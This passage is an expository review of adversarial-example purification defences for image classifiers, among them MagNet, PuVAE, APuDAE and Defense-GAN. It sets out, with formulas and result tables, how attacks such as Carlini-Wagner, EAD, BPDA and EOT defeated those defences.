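A low threshold catches smaller perturbations but also rejects more clean images. Meng and Chen set the threshold without adversarial examples, by choosing an acceptable rate of false positives (clean images that the detector rejects). On MNIST they allowed each detector to reject 0.1% of 5,000 validation images, or five images. In effect, this puts the threshold where only the five largest reconstruction errors exceed it.

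The norm p also affects which errors a detector is most sensitive to. The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences, responds to small errors spread over many pixels. The ℓ2 norm gives more weight to large errors in a few pixels. MagNet uses one detector with each norm on MNIST.

The other kind of detector also consults the classifier. It compares the classifier's probabilities for the original image, P = f(x), with those for the reconstruction, Q = f(ae(x)). For a normal image the two should nearly agree. For an adversarial one, even a small reconstruction error may hide a large change in the classifier's answer. Meng and Chen measure the disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

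JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

If reconstruction changes the probabilities of a 3 and a 7 from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.98 and 0.02, the divergence is about 0.0009. If it changes them from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.37. The maximum is log 2, about 0.69.

When the classifier is very confident, this divergence can be close to zero even if the logits change a lot. Suppose the logits of the two leading digits are 20 and 0 for the original image and 10 and 0 for the reconstruction. Both give the leading digit a probability of almost exactly 1, so the divergence is almost zero even though the margin has halved. Meng and Chen therefore divide all logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. At T = 10 the two probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, which makes the divergence much larger. They used this detector on CIFAR-10,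 with T = 10 and T = 40, but left it out on MNIST because the reconstruction-error detectors and the reformer already seemed sufficient.

MagNet's reformer handles adversarial examples that lie too close to the manifold of clean images to be detected. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise instead, but noise moves both clean and adversarial images in arbitrary directions. They chose an autoencoder because it should leave a clean digit nearly unchanged and move an altered one towards the manifold.

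The detectors and the reformer complement each other. Raising the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter κ makes the attacker's changes larger, so they are harder for the reformer to undo but easier for the detectors to find. At intermediate values of κ, neither may work well. Meng and Chen saw accuracy dip at such values on CIFAR-10, though it stayed above 80%.

To protect MagNet against an attacker who knows its design, they also proposed training several autoencoders and choosing one at random for each session or image. This only helps if an adversarial example for one autoencoder usually fails on the others, so the training loss rewards differences between them:

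Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), a(x))

Here MSE is the mean squared error, a(x) is the average of all the reconstructions, and α sets how strongly training favours diversity over accurate copying.

### MagNet's own results

For MNIST, Meng and Chen used a classifier with 99.4% clean accuracy, which fell to 99.1% with MagNet in front. They then tested ten untargeted attacks, in which any wrong digit counts as a success. All ten were oblivious attacks by someone who knew the classifier's parameters:

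| Attack | Norm | Budget | Accuracy without MagNet | Accuracy with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepFool | ℓ∞ | none | 19.1% | 99.4% |
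| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ2 | none | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ∞ | none | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ0 | none | 0.0% | 92.0% |

DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Accuracy exceeded 99% under nine of the ten attacks, and under the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack at every confidence level tested from 0 to 40. These figures count a rejected attack image as a correct decision, so accuracy under attack can exceed accuracy on clean digits.

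The larger FGSM budget, ε = 0.01, is only one thirtieth of the common 0.3, so the 100% figures do not show how MagNet would do at ε = 0.1 or 0.3. The undefended network was also surprisingly fragile. Its accuracy fell to 72.0% under the iterative attack at ε = 0.01, while the ordinary network that Hummel and colleagues trained kept 97.58% under PGD at twice that budget. The Carlini-Wagner rows are more informative, because those attacks always fooled the undefended network. MagNet's worst result among them is against the ℓ0 version, which changes as few pixels as possible but may change each one a great deal.

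Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet resists white-box attacks. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the reformer, every resulting adversarial example fooled it. Their detailed experiment used CIFAR-10, with eight autoencoders and the confidence parameter set to 0. They removed the detectors because the published attack could handle only one network at a time.

An attack computed through one autoencoder left accuracy at 0.0% if MagNet used the same one, and at about 92% to 93% if it used another. With a random choice among the eight, accuracy was about 81%. This is simply the average of one complete failure and seven near-successes:

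(0 + 7 × 92.7) / 8 = 81.1

MagNet's random choice of autoencoder helped only because adversarial examples for one autoencoder rarely worked on the others. Meng and Chen did not test an attack on all eight at once.

### The grey-box attack on MagNet

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested such an attacker against MagNet, including its detectors. They kept Meng and Chen's grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the autoencoders' design but not their parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own to serve as detectors and reformers, all different from the 16 that the defender used. They then looked for a change to the image that would fool every local copy, hoping it would transfer to the real MagNet.

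For a chosen wrong digit t, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L_C(x + δ) + d · L_D(x + δ)

L_C(x′) = Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

L_D(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Rⱼ is a local reformer, and z(Rⱼ(x′)) gives the classifier's logits after that reformer has cleaned the image. L_C is the ordinary Carlini-Wagner margin, computed through each reformer and summed. Dⱼ is the reconstruction error that a local detector measures, and τⱼ is the detector's threshold. If the threshold is 3, an error of 3.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, and an error of 3 or less adds nothing. A binary search sets the weights c and d together.

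Two safety margins help the attack transfer. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 1, which requires the target digit to score clearly higher than every other digit after the image passes through each local reformer. They also made the local detectors stricter than the real ones, with thresholds that reject 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. An image that passes the stricter detectors is likely to pass the defender's.

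They ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent on each of the first 1,000 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target:

| MNIST classifier | Targeted success rate | Mean ℓ2 length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
| With MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make changes about 37% longer and stopped only 1% of the attacks. The changes had a length of 2.25, still far less than it typically takes to turn an image of one digit into a real image of another. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and they expected tuning to make the changes shorter. The attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

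These results are consistent with Meng and Chen's finding that adversarial examples rarely transfer between autoencoders. Meng and Chen fitted each example to one autoencoder, and their examples barely crossed the decision boundary. An example that fools 32 autoencoders by some margin is more likely to exploit a weakness they share, which a 33rd autoencoder of the same design will probably have too.

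Carlini and Wagner also examined APE-GAN, a similar purifier that trains a generative adversarial network, rather than a plain autoencoder, to turn adversarial examples back into clean images. They ran their ℓ2 attack through the purifier with full knowledge of it. The attack always succeeded on MNIST, with an average change of 2.17, compared with 2.04 for the undefended network.

They also found that the "cleaned" images were an average distance of 5.8 from the originals, up from 4.3 before cleaning. (These distances can't be on the same scale as the 2.17, but they can still be compared with each other.) The purifier had made the adversarial changes worse, turning faint added lines into stronger ones. A purifier is itself a neural network, so an attacker can find inputs that make it fail, just as with a classifier.

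### An oblivious attack that gets through

After Carlini and Wagner's test, a defender could still hope that MagNet would hold against attackers who didn't know about it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, showed that it doesn't. They used the elastic-net attack, or EAD, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

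minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁

At β = 0 this is the ordinary ℓ2 attack. For larger β, the attacker takes a gradient step and then compares each pixel with its original value. The attacker restores the original value if the difference is at most β, and otherwise shrinks the difference by β. With β = 0.1, a change of 0.08 disappears and a change of 0.6 becomes 0.5. The resulting perturbation alters fewer pixels but changes them more sharply.

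Lu and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified test digits and computed untargeted attacks against the undefended classifier, at confidence levels from 0 to 40. An attack succeeded if the image passed the detectors and the classifier still mislabelled it after reforming. Against the default MagNet, the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on at most 10% of the images, and EAD on up to 90.2%.

Their MagNet was weaker than the published one. They could not reproduce Meng and Chen's results, even with the published training settings, and trained their own version. That may account for some of EAD's success, but not for the gap between 10% and 90%, because both attacks faced the same system. EAD's changes were also longer in ℓ2, averaging 2.80 for the most successful setting, compared with 1.48 for the best Carlini-Wagner setting. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either, since raising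 the confidence of the Carlini-Wagner attack lengthens its changes too and never took its success rate above 10%. (The ℓ1 lengths in the paper can't be ordinary ℓ1 norms, because many are smaller than the corresponding ℓ2 lengths, which is mathematically impossible.)

Lu and colleagues attribute the result to the ℓ1 penalty, which removes changes to unimportant pixels and leaves sharp ones that transfer better. Another possible reason is that a few strong changes look more like pen strokes than faint speckle does. An autoencoder trained on digits has learned to reproduce strokes, so it may preserve these changes with little reconstruction error. MagNet's weakest published result, 92.0% under the ℓ0 attack, fits this explanation.

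With advice from Meng, they then tried to strengthen MagNet, by adding the two Jensen-Shannon detectors from CIFAR-10 and by increasing the number of filters per layer from 3 to 256:

| MagNet on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Highest EAD success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| With Jensen-Shannon detectors | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| With 256 filters | 99.24% | 94.3% |
| With both | 97.55% | 66.3% |

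The extra detectors helped most, but they lowered clean accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Larger autoencoders reproduced clean digits better but made the best EAD attack slightly more successful. Training the autoencoders to minimise absolute instead of squared error didn't solve the problem either.

### PuVAE: one reconstruction for each digit

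Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, replaced MagNet's plain autoencoder with a conditional variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder's encoder returns two lists of numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each part of the code. The network then draws the code at random,

z = μ + σ · n, where n is Gaussian noise

and the decoder turns z into an image. A penalty during training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. For each part of the code it is

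½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. The network therefore cannot hide unusual images in remote corners of the code space. "Conditional" means that the encoder and the decoder also receive a digit label.

PuVAE reconstructs an incoming image ten times, once for each digit label, because the correct label is unknown. It then measures the distance between each reconstruction and the input, and passes the closest reconstruction to the classifier. For a 7 with adversarial noise, the reconstruction as a 7 should be closest, and it should lack the noise because the decoder was trained on clean digits.

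The training loss combines the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error, the penalty on the codes, and the cross-entropy of a separate classifier applied to the reconstruction, with the requested digit as the target label. Hwang and colleagues gave these terms weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 10, respectively. With these settings, the decoder produces a recognisable 3 when given the label 3, even if the input is a 7. Other weights produced stranger images and lower accuracy under attack. At test time, Hwang's team reduced the noise in the code to a tenth of its training level.

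With this design, PuVAE largely classifies the image itself. If the reconstruction for each label reliably looks like that digit, choosing the closest one already determines the classifier's output. An attacker then has to make a wrong label's reconstruction closer to the input than the right label's. Both distances are differentiable functions of the input, so PGD could reduce one and increase the other. Choosing among the ten candidates is a discrete step, but most small changes to the input don't alter the choice, and the attacker can differentiate through the selected candidate. Averaging over several runs would deal with the random noise.

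Hwang and colleagues reported no such test. They computed their attacks on the classifier alone, targeting random wrong digits. At ε = 0.3, one of their two MNIST classifiers with PuVAE kept 81.33% accuracy under FGSM but 92.33% under the iterative version, although the iterative attack had fooled the undefended classifier every time. Taking many small steps may fit the examples too closely to the bare classifier, so that they transfer poorly to the purified system. The figures are therefore little guide to how well an iterative attack on the whole system would work.

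PuVAE's main practical advantage is speed. It purified a batch of 128 digits in 0.11 seconds, since it needs no search for each image.

### Purifying by lowering the reconstruction error

MagNet and PuVAE both hand the classifier an image that a decoder has drawn. A decoder may lose detail, and an attacker can easily differentiate through a single pass. Samangouei and colleagues likewise regard the single pass through an encoder as a weakness of MagNet under white-box attacks, and Defense-GAN searches for a latent code by gradient descent instead. In his 2022 thesis, Kalaria moved the search to the pixels. The purifier keeps the incoming image and looks for a small correction v that makes it easier for a variational autoencoder to reproduce:

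minimise c‖v‖₂² + ‖(x + v) − ae(x + v)‖₂²

The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second lowers its reconstruction error. The classifier receives x + v, not the autoencoder's output.

APuDAE, from Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, keeps this idea but uses a denoising autoencoder. During training this network receives a clean image with added Gaussian noise and has to return the clean one. The strength of the noise varies at random, so that the network does not specialise in one level. Extra connections carry detail from the encoder's layers directly to the matching layers of the decoder. On MNIST, purification then takes 15 gradient steps with α = 0.01:

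xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ − α ∇‖xᵗ − ae(xᵗ)‖₂²

This resembles PGD, but the defender takes the steps and the loss is the reconstruction error. In the earlier two-pixel example, MagNet would replace (0.6, 0.4) with (0.5, 0.5) in one pass. APuDAE's first step gives (0.598, 0.402), and each later step reduces the remaining distance to the line by 2%. After 15 steps, the image is about (0.574, 0.426), and roughly a quarter of the abnormal difference is gone.

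Kalaria and colleagues compared the two ways of using the same autoencoder under oblivious attacks at ε = 0.1 on MNIST:

| Attack | Autoencoder's output | Fifteen gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| FGSM | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| PGD | 91.2% | 95.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, clipped to the budget | 90.7% | 95.3% |

The gradient steps did better under every attack. The two methods had the same clean accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the autoencoder's output gave 79.0% and fifteen gradient steps gave 85.3%. The CIFAR-10 result supports one argument for the gradient steps, which was that an autoencoder blurs the image and so lowers clean accuracy.

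Even the gradient steps alter clean CIFAR-10 images more than necessary. In one variant, Kalaria and colleagues minimise max(E − μ, 0)/σ, where E is the squared reconstruction error, μ is its average for clean training images and σ measures its spread. The steps then stop reducing the error once it falls to μ. This raised clean accuracy to 90.7% and barely changed accuracy under the iterative attack.

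### Whether an attacker can differentiate APuDAE

Kalaria and colleagues also argue that purification by gradient steps is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot attack the purifier and the classifier together. The update as they define it does not support this. Each step computes a gradient and subtracts a multiple of it from the image, and the result is an ordinary function of the input. In the two-pixel example, the 15 steps leave the average of the pixels unchanged and multiply their difference by

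0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

The derivative is therefore 1 in one direction and 0.74 in the other, which gives the attacker a perfectly usable gradient.

The same holds for 784 pixels. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared reconstruction error at the current image, the derivative of one step is I − αH, where I is the identity matrix. The chain rule gives the derivative of the whole purifier as a product of 15 such matrices:

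(I − αH₁₄)(I − αH₁₃) ⋯ (I − αH₀)

Standard software can record the 15 steps and work backwards through them, a technique called unrolling, so the attacker doesn't need to write these matrices out. This takes more memory and time than differentiating through a single pass, but the network is small and the images have only 784 pixels. The derivative of the autoencoder's ReLU units jumps at some points, but attackers routinely differentiate through ordinary classifiers that use the same units.

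The code may differ from the printed formula. Kalaria remarks in the thesis that, with a constant learning rate, clean and adversarial images move the same distance, which suggests that the steps have a fixed length. If each step used only the sign of the gradient, a pixel could move by up to 0.15 in 15 steps, enough to undo a change of 0.1. Unrolling would then fail, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. The attacker could still compute the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, which is a reasonable approximation when the corrections are small. Kalaria and colleagues note, in discussing other defences, that attackers can overcome blocked gradients by approximating them.

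The APuDAE paper also presents two counter-attacks. Counter-attack A computes the gradient through a single pass of the autoencoder instead of all 15 purification steps. Counter-attack B leaves the purifier out of the classification loss but adds a term for the reconstruction error, so that the attacked image fools the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. APuDAE would then change the image very little.

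The thesis reports accuracies of 68.0% and 50.7% under the two attacks without naming a dataset. They match the CIFAR-10 figures in the later paper exactly, so they aren't MNIST results. (The thesis describes its purifier as a variational autoencoder and the paper describes a denoising one, which leaves it unclear which network produced them.) The paper adds results for MNIST:

| Attack on MNIST | Autoencoder's output | APuDAE |
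|---|---|---|
| PGD, oblivious | 91.2% | 95.1% |
| Counter-attack A | 79.9% | 89.1% |
| Counter-attack B | 81.5% | 85.7% |

The printed formulas do not quite match these descriptions. The formula for counter-attack A omits the autoencoder, which would make it the ordinary oblivious attack. The lower accuracies under this attack suggest that the code did include the autoencoder. The formula for counter-attack B adds the reconstruction error to a loss that the attacker maximises. With a positive weight, this would raise the error and make the image look less normal, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Kalaria and colleagues chose the weight that gave the worst result for the defence on each dataset, so the weight may have been negative.

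Neither attack differentiates through APuDAE's 15 steps. Counter-attack A uses the correct gradient for the version that passes on the autoencoder's output, but only a rough substitute for APuDAE's gradient, so part of APuDAE's apparent advantage may come from the attack being less suited to it. APuDAE's accuracy at ε = 0.1 is at most 85.7%, and an attack that differentiates through all 15 steps and uses several restarts could well lower that figure.

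## Purification with a generative adversarial network: Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN finds the closest match to each image that a generative network can produce, then classifies that match. The Defense-GAN paper reported accuracies above 90% on MNIST under white-box attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lowered accuracy to 55% with an attack that used an approximate gradient. The 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) lowered it to 3% by searching among the images that the generative network can produce.

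### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator D sees both real training images and images from G, and learns to tell them apart. In the original design, D outputs the probability that an image is real, and the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

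min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a random training image, z is a random code and E is the average. D raises the total by giving real digits a high probability and generated ones a low one. G lowers it by generating digits that D classifies as real. Ideally, generated images have the same distribution as real ones, and D does no better than chance at telling them apart.

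GANs of this kind are difficult to train, so Samangouei and colleagues used a variant called a Wasserstein GAN. Its D gives each image a score instead of a probability, and the two networks compete over the difference in average score:

min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

Training also limits how quickly the score can change from one image to the next, since D could otherwise widen the difference without end.

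After training, the defender needs only G. Its range, the set of all images it can generate, approximates the set of ordinary digits. Under ideal conditions, the average distance from a real image to the nearest image in the range approaches zero as training continues, so clean digits should pass through Defense-GAN almost unchanged. Samangouei and colleagues hypothesised that Defense-GAN would reduce adversarial noise, because G has learned to generate only clean digits.

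### Searching for the closest digit

A GAN has no encoder, so Defense-GAN has to search for the code that best matches an image x:

1. Draw R random codes.
2. From each one, take L gradient steps that reduce the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖₂².
3. Keep the code z* whose image is closest to x.
4. Pass G(z*) to the classifier.

Each step has the form

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η ∇‖G(zₜ) − x‖₂²

where η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to the code. With the usual settings, L = 200 and R = 10, this makes 2,000 gradient steps for every image. The restarts are necessary because the distance has many local minima. A search that begins at a code for a 1 may get stuck at a narrow 7 when the image shows a 4.

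The defender can train the classifier on the original images or on G's reconstructions of them. Samangouei and colleagues tried both and found little difference. They also proposed a detector that rejects an image if its distance from G(z*) exceeds a threshold, similar to MagNet's use of reconstruction error.

### The effect of more steps and restarts

To choose L and R, Samangouei and colleagues measured accuracy on clean digits and under a black-box FGSM attack at ε = 0.3. The attacker computed the changes on a substitute network with a different architecture. These are the results for a classifier trained on reconstructions:

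| L | R | Gradient steps per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 92.73% | 79.55% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 97.28% | 89.53% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 98.60% | 92.10% |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 98.69% | 93.32% |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 99.34% | 93.19% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 16,000 | 99.63% | 90.81% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 70.35% | 53.29% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 95.23% | 81.99% |
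| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 99.66% | 94.56% |

Clean accuracy keeps rising with L, but accuracy under attack peaks at around 400 steps and then falls. The reason is that the defender doesn't have the clean image x. The search can only reduce the distance to the attacked image,

‖G(z) − (x + δ)‖₂²

The early steps probably settle the digit's identity, slant and stroke width, which account for most of the distance. Part of the remaining distance comes from δ, and later steps can reduce it by reproducing some of that noise, for example as a thicker stroke or a grey edge. On a clean image, these later steps only improve the copy.

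Restarts matter even more. With a single start, Defense-GAN misclassifies almost 30% of clean digits. With 2,000 steps in total, 20 searches of 100 steps did better than 10 searches of 200, both on clean digits and under attack. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

They then varied the budget of the black-box FGSM attack, with L = 400 and R = 10:

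| ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under black-box FGSM |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.64% |
| 0.15 | 98.36% |
| 0.20 | 97.72% |
| 0.25 | 96.41% |
| 0.30 | 93.07% |

(The paper labels these as results for the classifier trained on reconstructions. Elsewhere it gives 93.07% for the one trained on original images, and 93.32% for the other. The difference is too small to matter.)

Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point between ε = 0.10 and 0.20, and by more than four between 0.20 and 0.30. The test is easy because the attacker takes a single step and works from a substitute network. The sweep also omits the undefended classifier's accuracies, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without Defense-GAN.

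### The cost per image

At L = 200 and R = 10, Defense-GAN took 0.675 seconds per image on one graphics processor, or nearly two hours for the 10,000 test digits. Samangouei and colleagues considered such times acceptable for most applications. Because the searches can run in parallel, going from 1 restart to 20 raised the time only from 0.543 to 0.825 seconds.

Later papers reported quite different times. *Defense-VAE* (2018), which proposes a faster purifier, reports that Defense-GAN took 441.81 seconds for 1,000 Fashion-MNIST clothing images at the same settings, or 0.44 seconds each. Doubling the restarts took as long as doubling the steps, and doubling both took 1,720 seconds. Hwang and colleagues needed about 14.8 seconds for a batch of 128 MNIST digits, or 0.12 seconds each, which was nearly 130 times as long as PuVAE took. When they limited both purifiers to one second, Defense-GAN's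 accuracy was far below its best.

Kalaria measured 2.8 seconds per image with half the usual steps (L = 100 and R = 10), and therefore tested Defense-GAN on 1,000 digits instead of all 10,000. Hardware and batch size probably explain much of the spread in running times. Running time also affects how well anyone can test the defence, since an attacker who runs the purifier at each of 1,000 attack steps needs 1,000 times as long per image as a single purification takes.

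### The argument that unrolling is too hard

Samangouei and colleagues argued that the search for z* protects Defense-GAN against white-box attacks. An attacker can easily differentiate through the generator and the classifier, but to find out how a pixel affects z*, the attacker has to unroll all L steps of the search. They described this computation as increasingly prohibitive for large L.

The derivative follows a simple recursion. Let Aₜ be the derivative of the code zₜ with respect to the image, Jₜ the derivative of G at zₜ, and Hₜ the matrix of second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to the code. Then

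Aₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) Aₜ + 2ηJₜᵀ

The number of steps alone doesn't make this unusable. Suppose again that images have two pixels and that both are equal in every normal image, so that G(z) = (z, z). Then H = 4, and with η = 0.1 each step multiplies the derivative with respect to each pixel by 0.6 and adds 0.2. The derivative settles at 0.5, which is correct because both pixels of the closest normal image equal the average of the two input pixels.

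A real generator is harder to differentiate through. Where the distance curves downwards along some direction of the code, the factor I − ηH exceeds 1 in that direction, so the gradient can explode. For example, a factor of 1.05 per step grows to about 17,000 over 200 steps. But only the restart that produced z* needs unrolling, because small changes to the image usually don't affect which restart is selected.

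As evidence, Samangouei and colleagues pointed out that one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM at L = 200 but only 94.7% at L = 25. The comparison is weak because a short search also reconstructs clean digits badly. Reducing L to 25 lowered clean accuracy to 92.73% for the classifier in the ablation table.

Their Carlini-Wagner result is a stronger reason for doubt. They ran this attack through the unrolled search with no limit on the size of the change, and accuracy on MNIST was still at least 91.6%. An attack with no such limit should succeed on nearly every image, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling had broken the gradients, a case of gradient masking.

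Even if no one could compute the gradient, the adversarial examples would still exist and count against robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one adds no robustness, and that limiting the attacker's computing time is not meaningful. The attacker may also find a way around the difficult step.

Unrolling has also become more practical. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacks several diffusion purifiers with exact gradients through every denoising step. It uses activation checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others during the gradient calculation. The attack shows that long purification loops can be differentiated, but it isn't direct evidence about Defense-GAN's accuracy because those purifiers clean images of web pages.

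### The backward-pass approximation

Athalye and colleagues avoided unrolling with a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It relies on the fact that a purifier g should return an image close to its input. In its simplest form, the attack works as follows:

1. Run the purifier normally on the current image x to get g(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(x).
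3. Use this as the gradient at x, as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged.
4. Take a step, keep the change small, and repeat from the new image.

For a loss L, the approximation is

∇L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L evaluated at the point g(x)

If a purifier is far from the identity function, the attacker can substitute a differentiable function that resembles it, but only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks worked much less well, or not at all, when they also used the substitute to compute the output, because the attack then targets a different system.

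The two-pixel example shows why a wrong gradient can still help an attack. The purifier replaces both pixels with their average. Suppose the loss gradient at the purified image is (3, 1). The true gradient through the purifier is (2, 2), but BPDA uses (3, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the true gradient changes the pixels by (0.2, 0.2) and BPDA changes them by (0.3, 0.1). Both raise the average by 0.2, so the purified image is the same. BPDA uses more of the perturbation budget, with a change of length 0.32 instead of 0.28, because the purifier discards part of BPDA's change.

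A BPDA attack that penalized the ℓ2 length of the change reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. Athalye and colleagues divide the ℓ2 length by the 784 pixels and report a largest successful change of 0.0051, which corresponds to a full length of about 4.0. A change of that length, spread evenly, would alter every pixel by 0.14. They considered the attack only a partial success. At the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, Carlini described completely breaking Defense-GAN as an open challenge.

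One possible reason for the 55% is that Defense-GAN redraws the whole digit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA's identity approximation works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave clean images nearly unchanged, but much less well for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. A GAN reconstruction may have the same problem, although the paper's explanation concerns diffusion models.

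### Adversarial digits within the generator's range

Athalye and colleagues also asked whether Defense-GAN would be secure if its search were perfect. They looked for adversarial examples that G itself can draw, by solving

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier makes a mistake. The attacker starts from the code that best reproduces x and changes the code instead of the pixels. This requires differentiating through the generator only once per step, with no inner search. Each example took 50,000 steps and less than a minute.

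The attack succeeded on every image, with an average ℓ2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Because the generator can produce these adversarial images, a perfect search would return them unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them. Defense-GAN with a perfect search would therefore have 0% accuracy against this attack.

But the examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is inaccurate because it begins at random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it usually ends at a slightly different image, which the classifier often labels correctly.

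These examples also undermine the proposed detector. Samangouei and colleagues expected adversarial images to lie further from the range of G than clean ones, but an image generated by G lies exactly in that range and can be closer to it than a real digit. Ordinary attacks can also be hard to detect. Kalaria tested how well the distance separates attacked digits from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Defense-GAN scored 0.77 for FGSM at ε = 0.15 and 0.65 for PGD at ε = 0.1.

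### Expectation over transformation and the 3% result

An attacker can deal with an unpredictable search by looking for an image that still fools the classifier when the search ends somewhere slightly different. EOT does this by averaging over several runs. If t is a random transformation inside the defence, the attacker maximises the average loss over t instead of the loss for one run. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

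∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))]

Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw several independent samples of the defence's randomness.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current image for each sample.
3. Average the gradients and take a step along the result.
4. Draw new samples for the next step.

Suppose four runs give gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 0 for one pixel. The average is 1, so the attacker raises the pixel's value. An attacker who saw only the second run would have lowered it. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradient samples per step against a CIFAR-10 defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step.

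Jalal and colleagues combined EOT with a search in the generator's range. Given a test image x, they solved

maximise over z: E[ m(G(z) + σu) ], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here m is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, u is a random vector of length 1, and σ sets the length of the noise. The noise simulates the error in Defense-GAN's search. If the classifier misclassifies most images near G(z), it will probably still be wrong when the search returns one of them instead of G(z).

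The attack starts from the code that best reproduces x. At each step, the attacker averages the margin over 100 random directions and changes the code to increase that average. A second variable sets the penalty for exceeding the distance limit. This variable grows while the image is too far from x and shrinks when the image is back within the limit. After several restarts, the attacker keeps the code with the largest average margin. The attack passes no gradient through Defense-GAN's 200-step search, so it avoids the difficulty of unrolling that search.

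Jalal and colleagues tested Defense-GAN with 20,000 steps and 20 restarts, following Athalye and colleagues, and found attacks for 97% of the 10,000 test digits, leaving 3% accuracy. With the original 200 steps and 10 restarts, accuracy was still only 5%, so the longer search does not explain most of the failure, although it could weaken the defence by rebuilding adversarial noise, as in the ablation. Because the shorter search gives more variable results, they tried six noise lengths from 1 to 3.5 in that test.

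Their paper presents this as a version of a more general attack, which searches for two codes z and z′ at once. The generator must draw similar images from them, but the classifier must give very different answers:

maximise the loss between C(G(z)) and C(G(z′)), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

In this formula, η is the largest permitted distance between an image and its reconstruction. The limit follows from the triangle inequality. If a real image lies within η of G(z), an attacked version lies within ε of the real image, and G(z′) lies within η of the attacked version, then G(z) and G(z′) are at most η + ε + η apart. The pair search covers every attack of this kind, but neither generated image has to resemble a test digit. Against Defense-GAN, Jalal and colleagues had to start from a given test image, so they searched for only one code.

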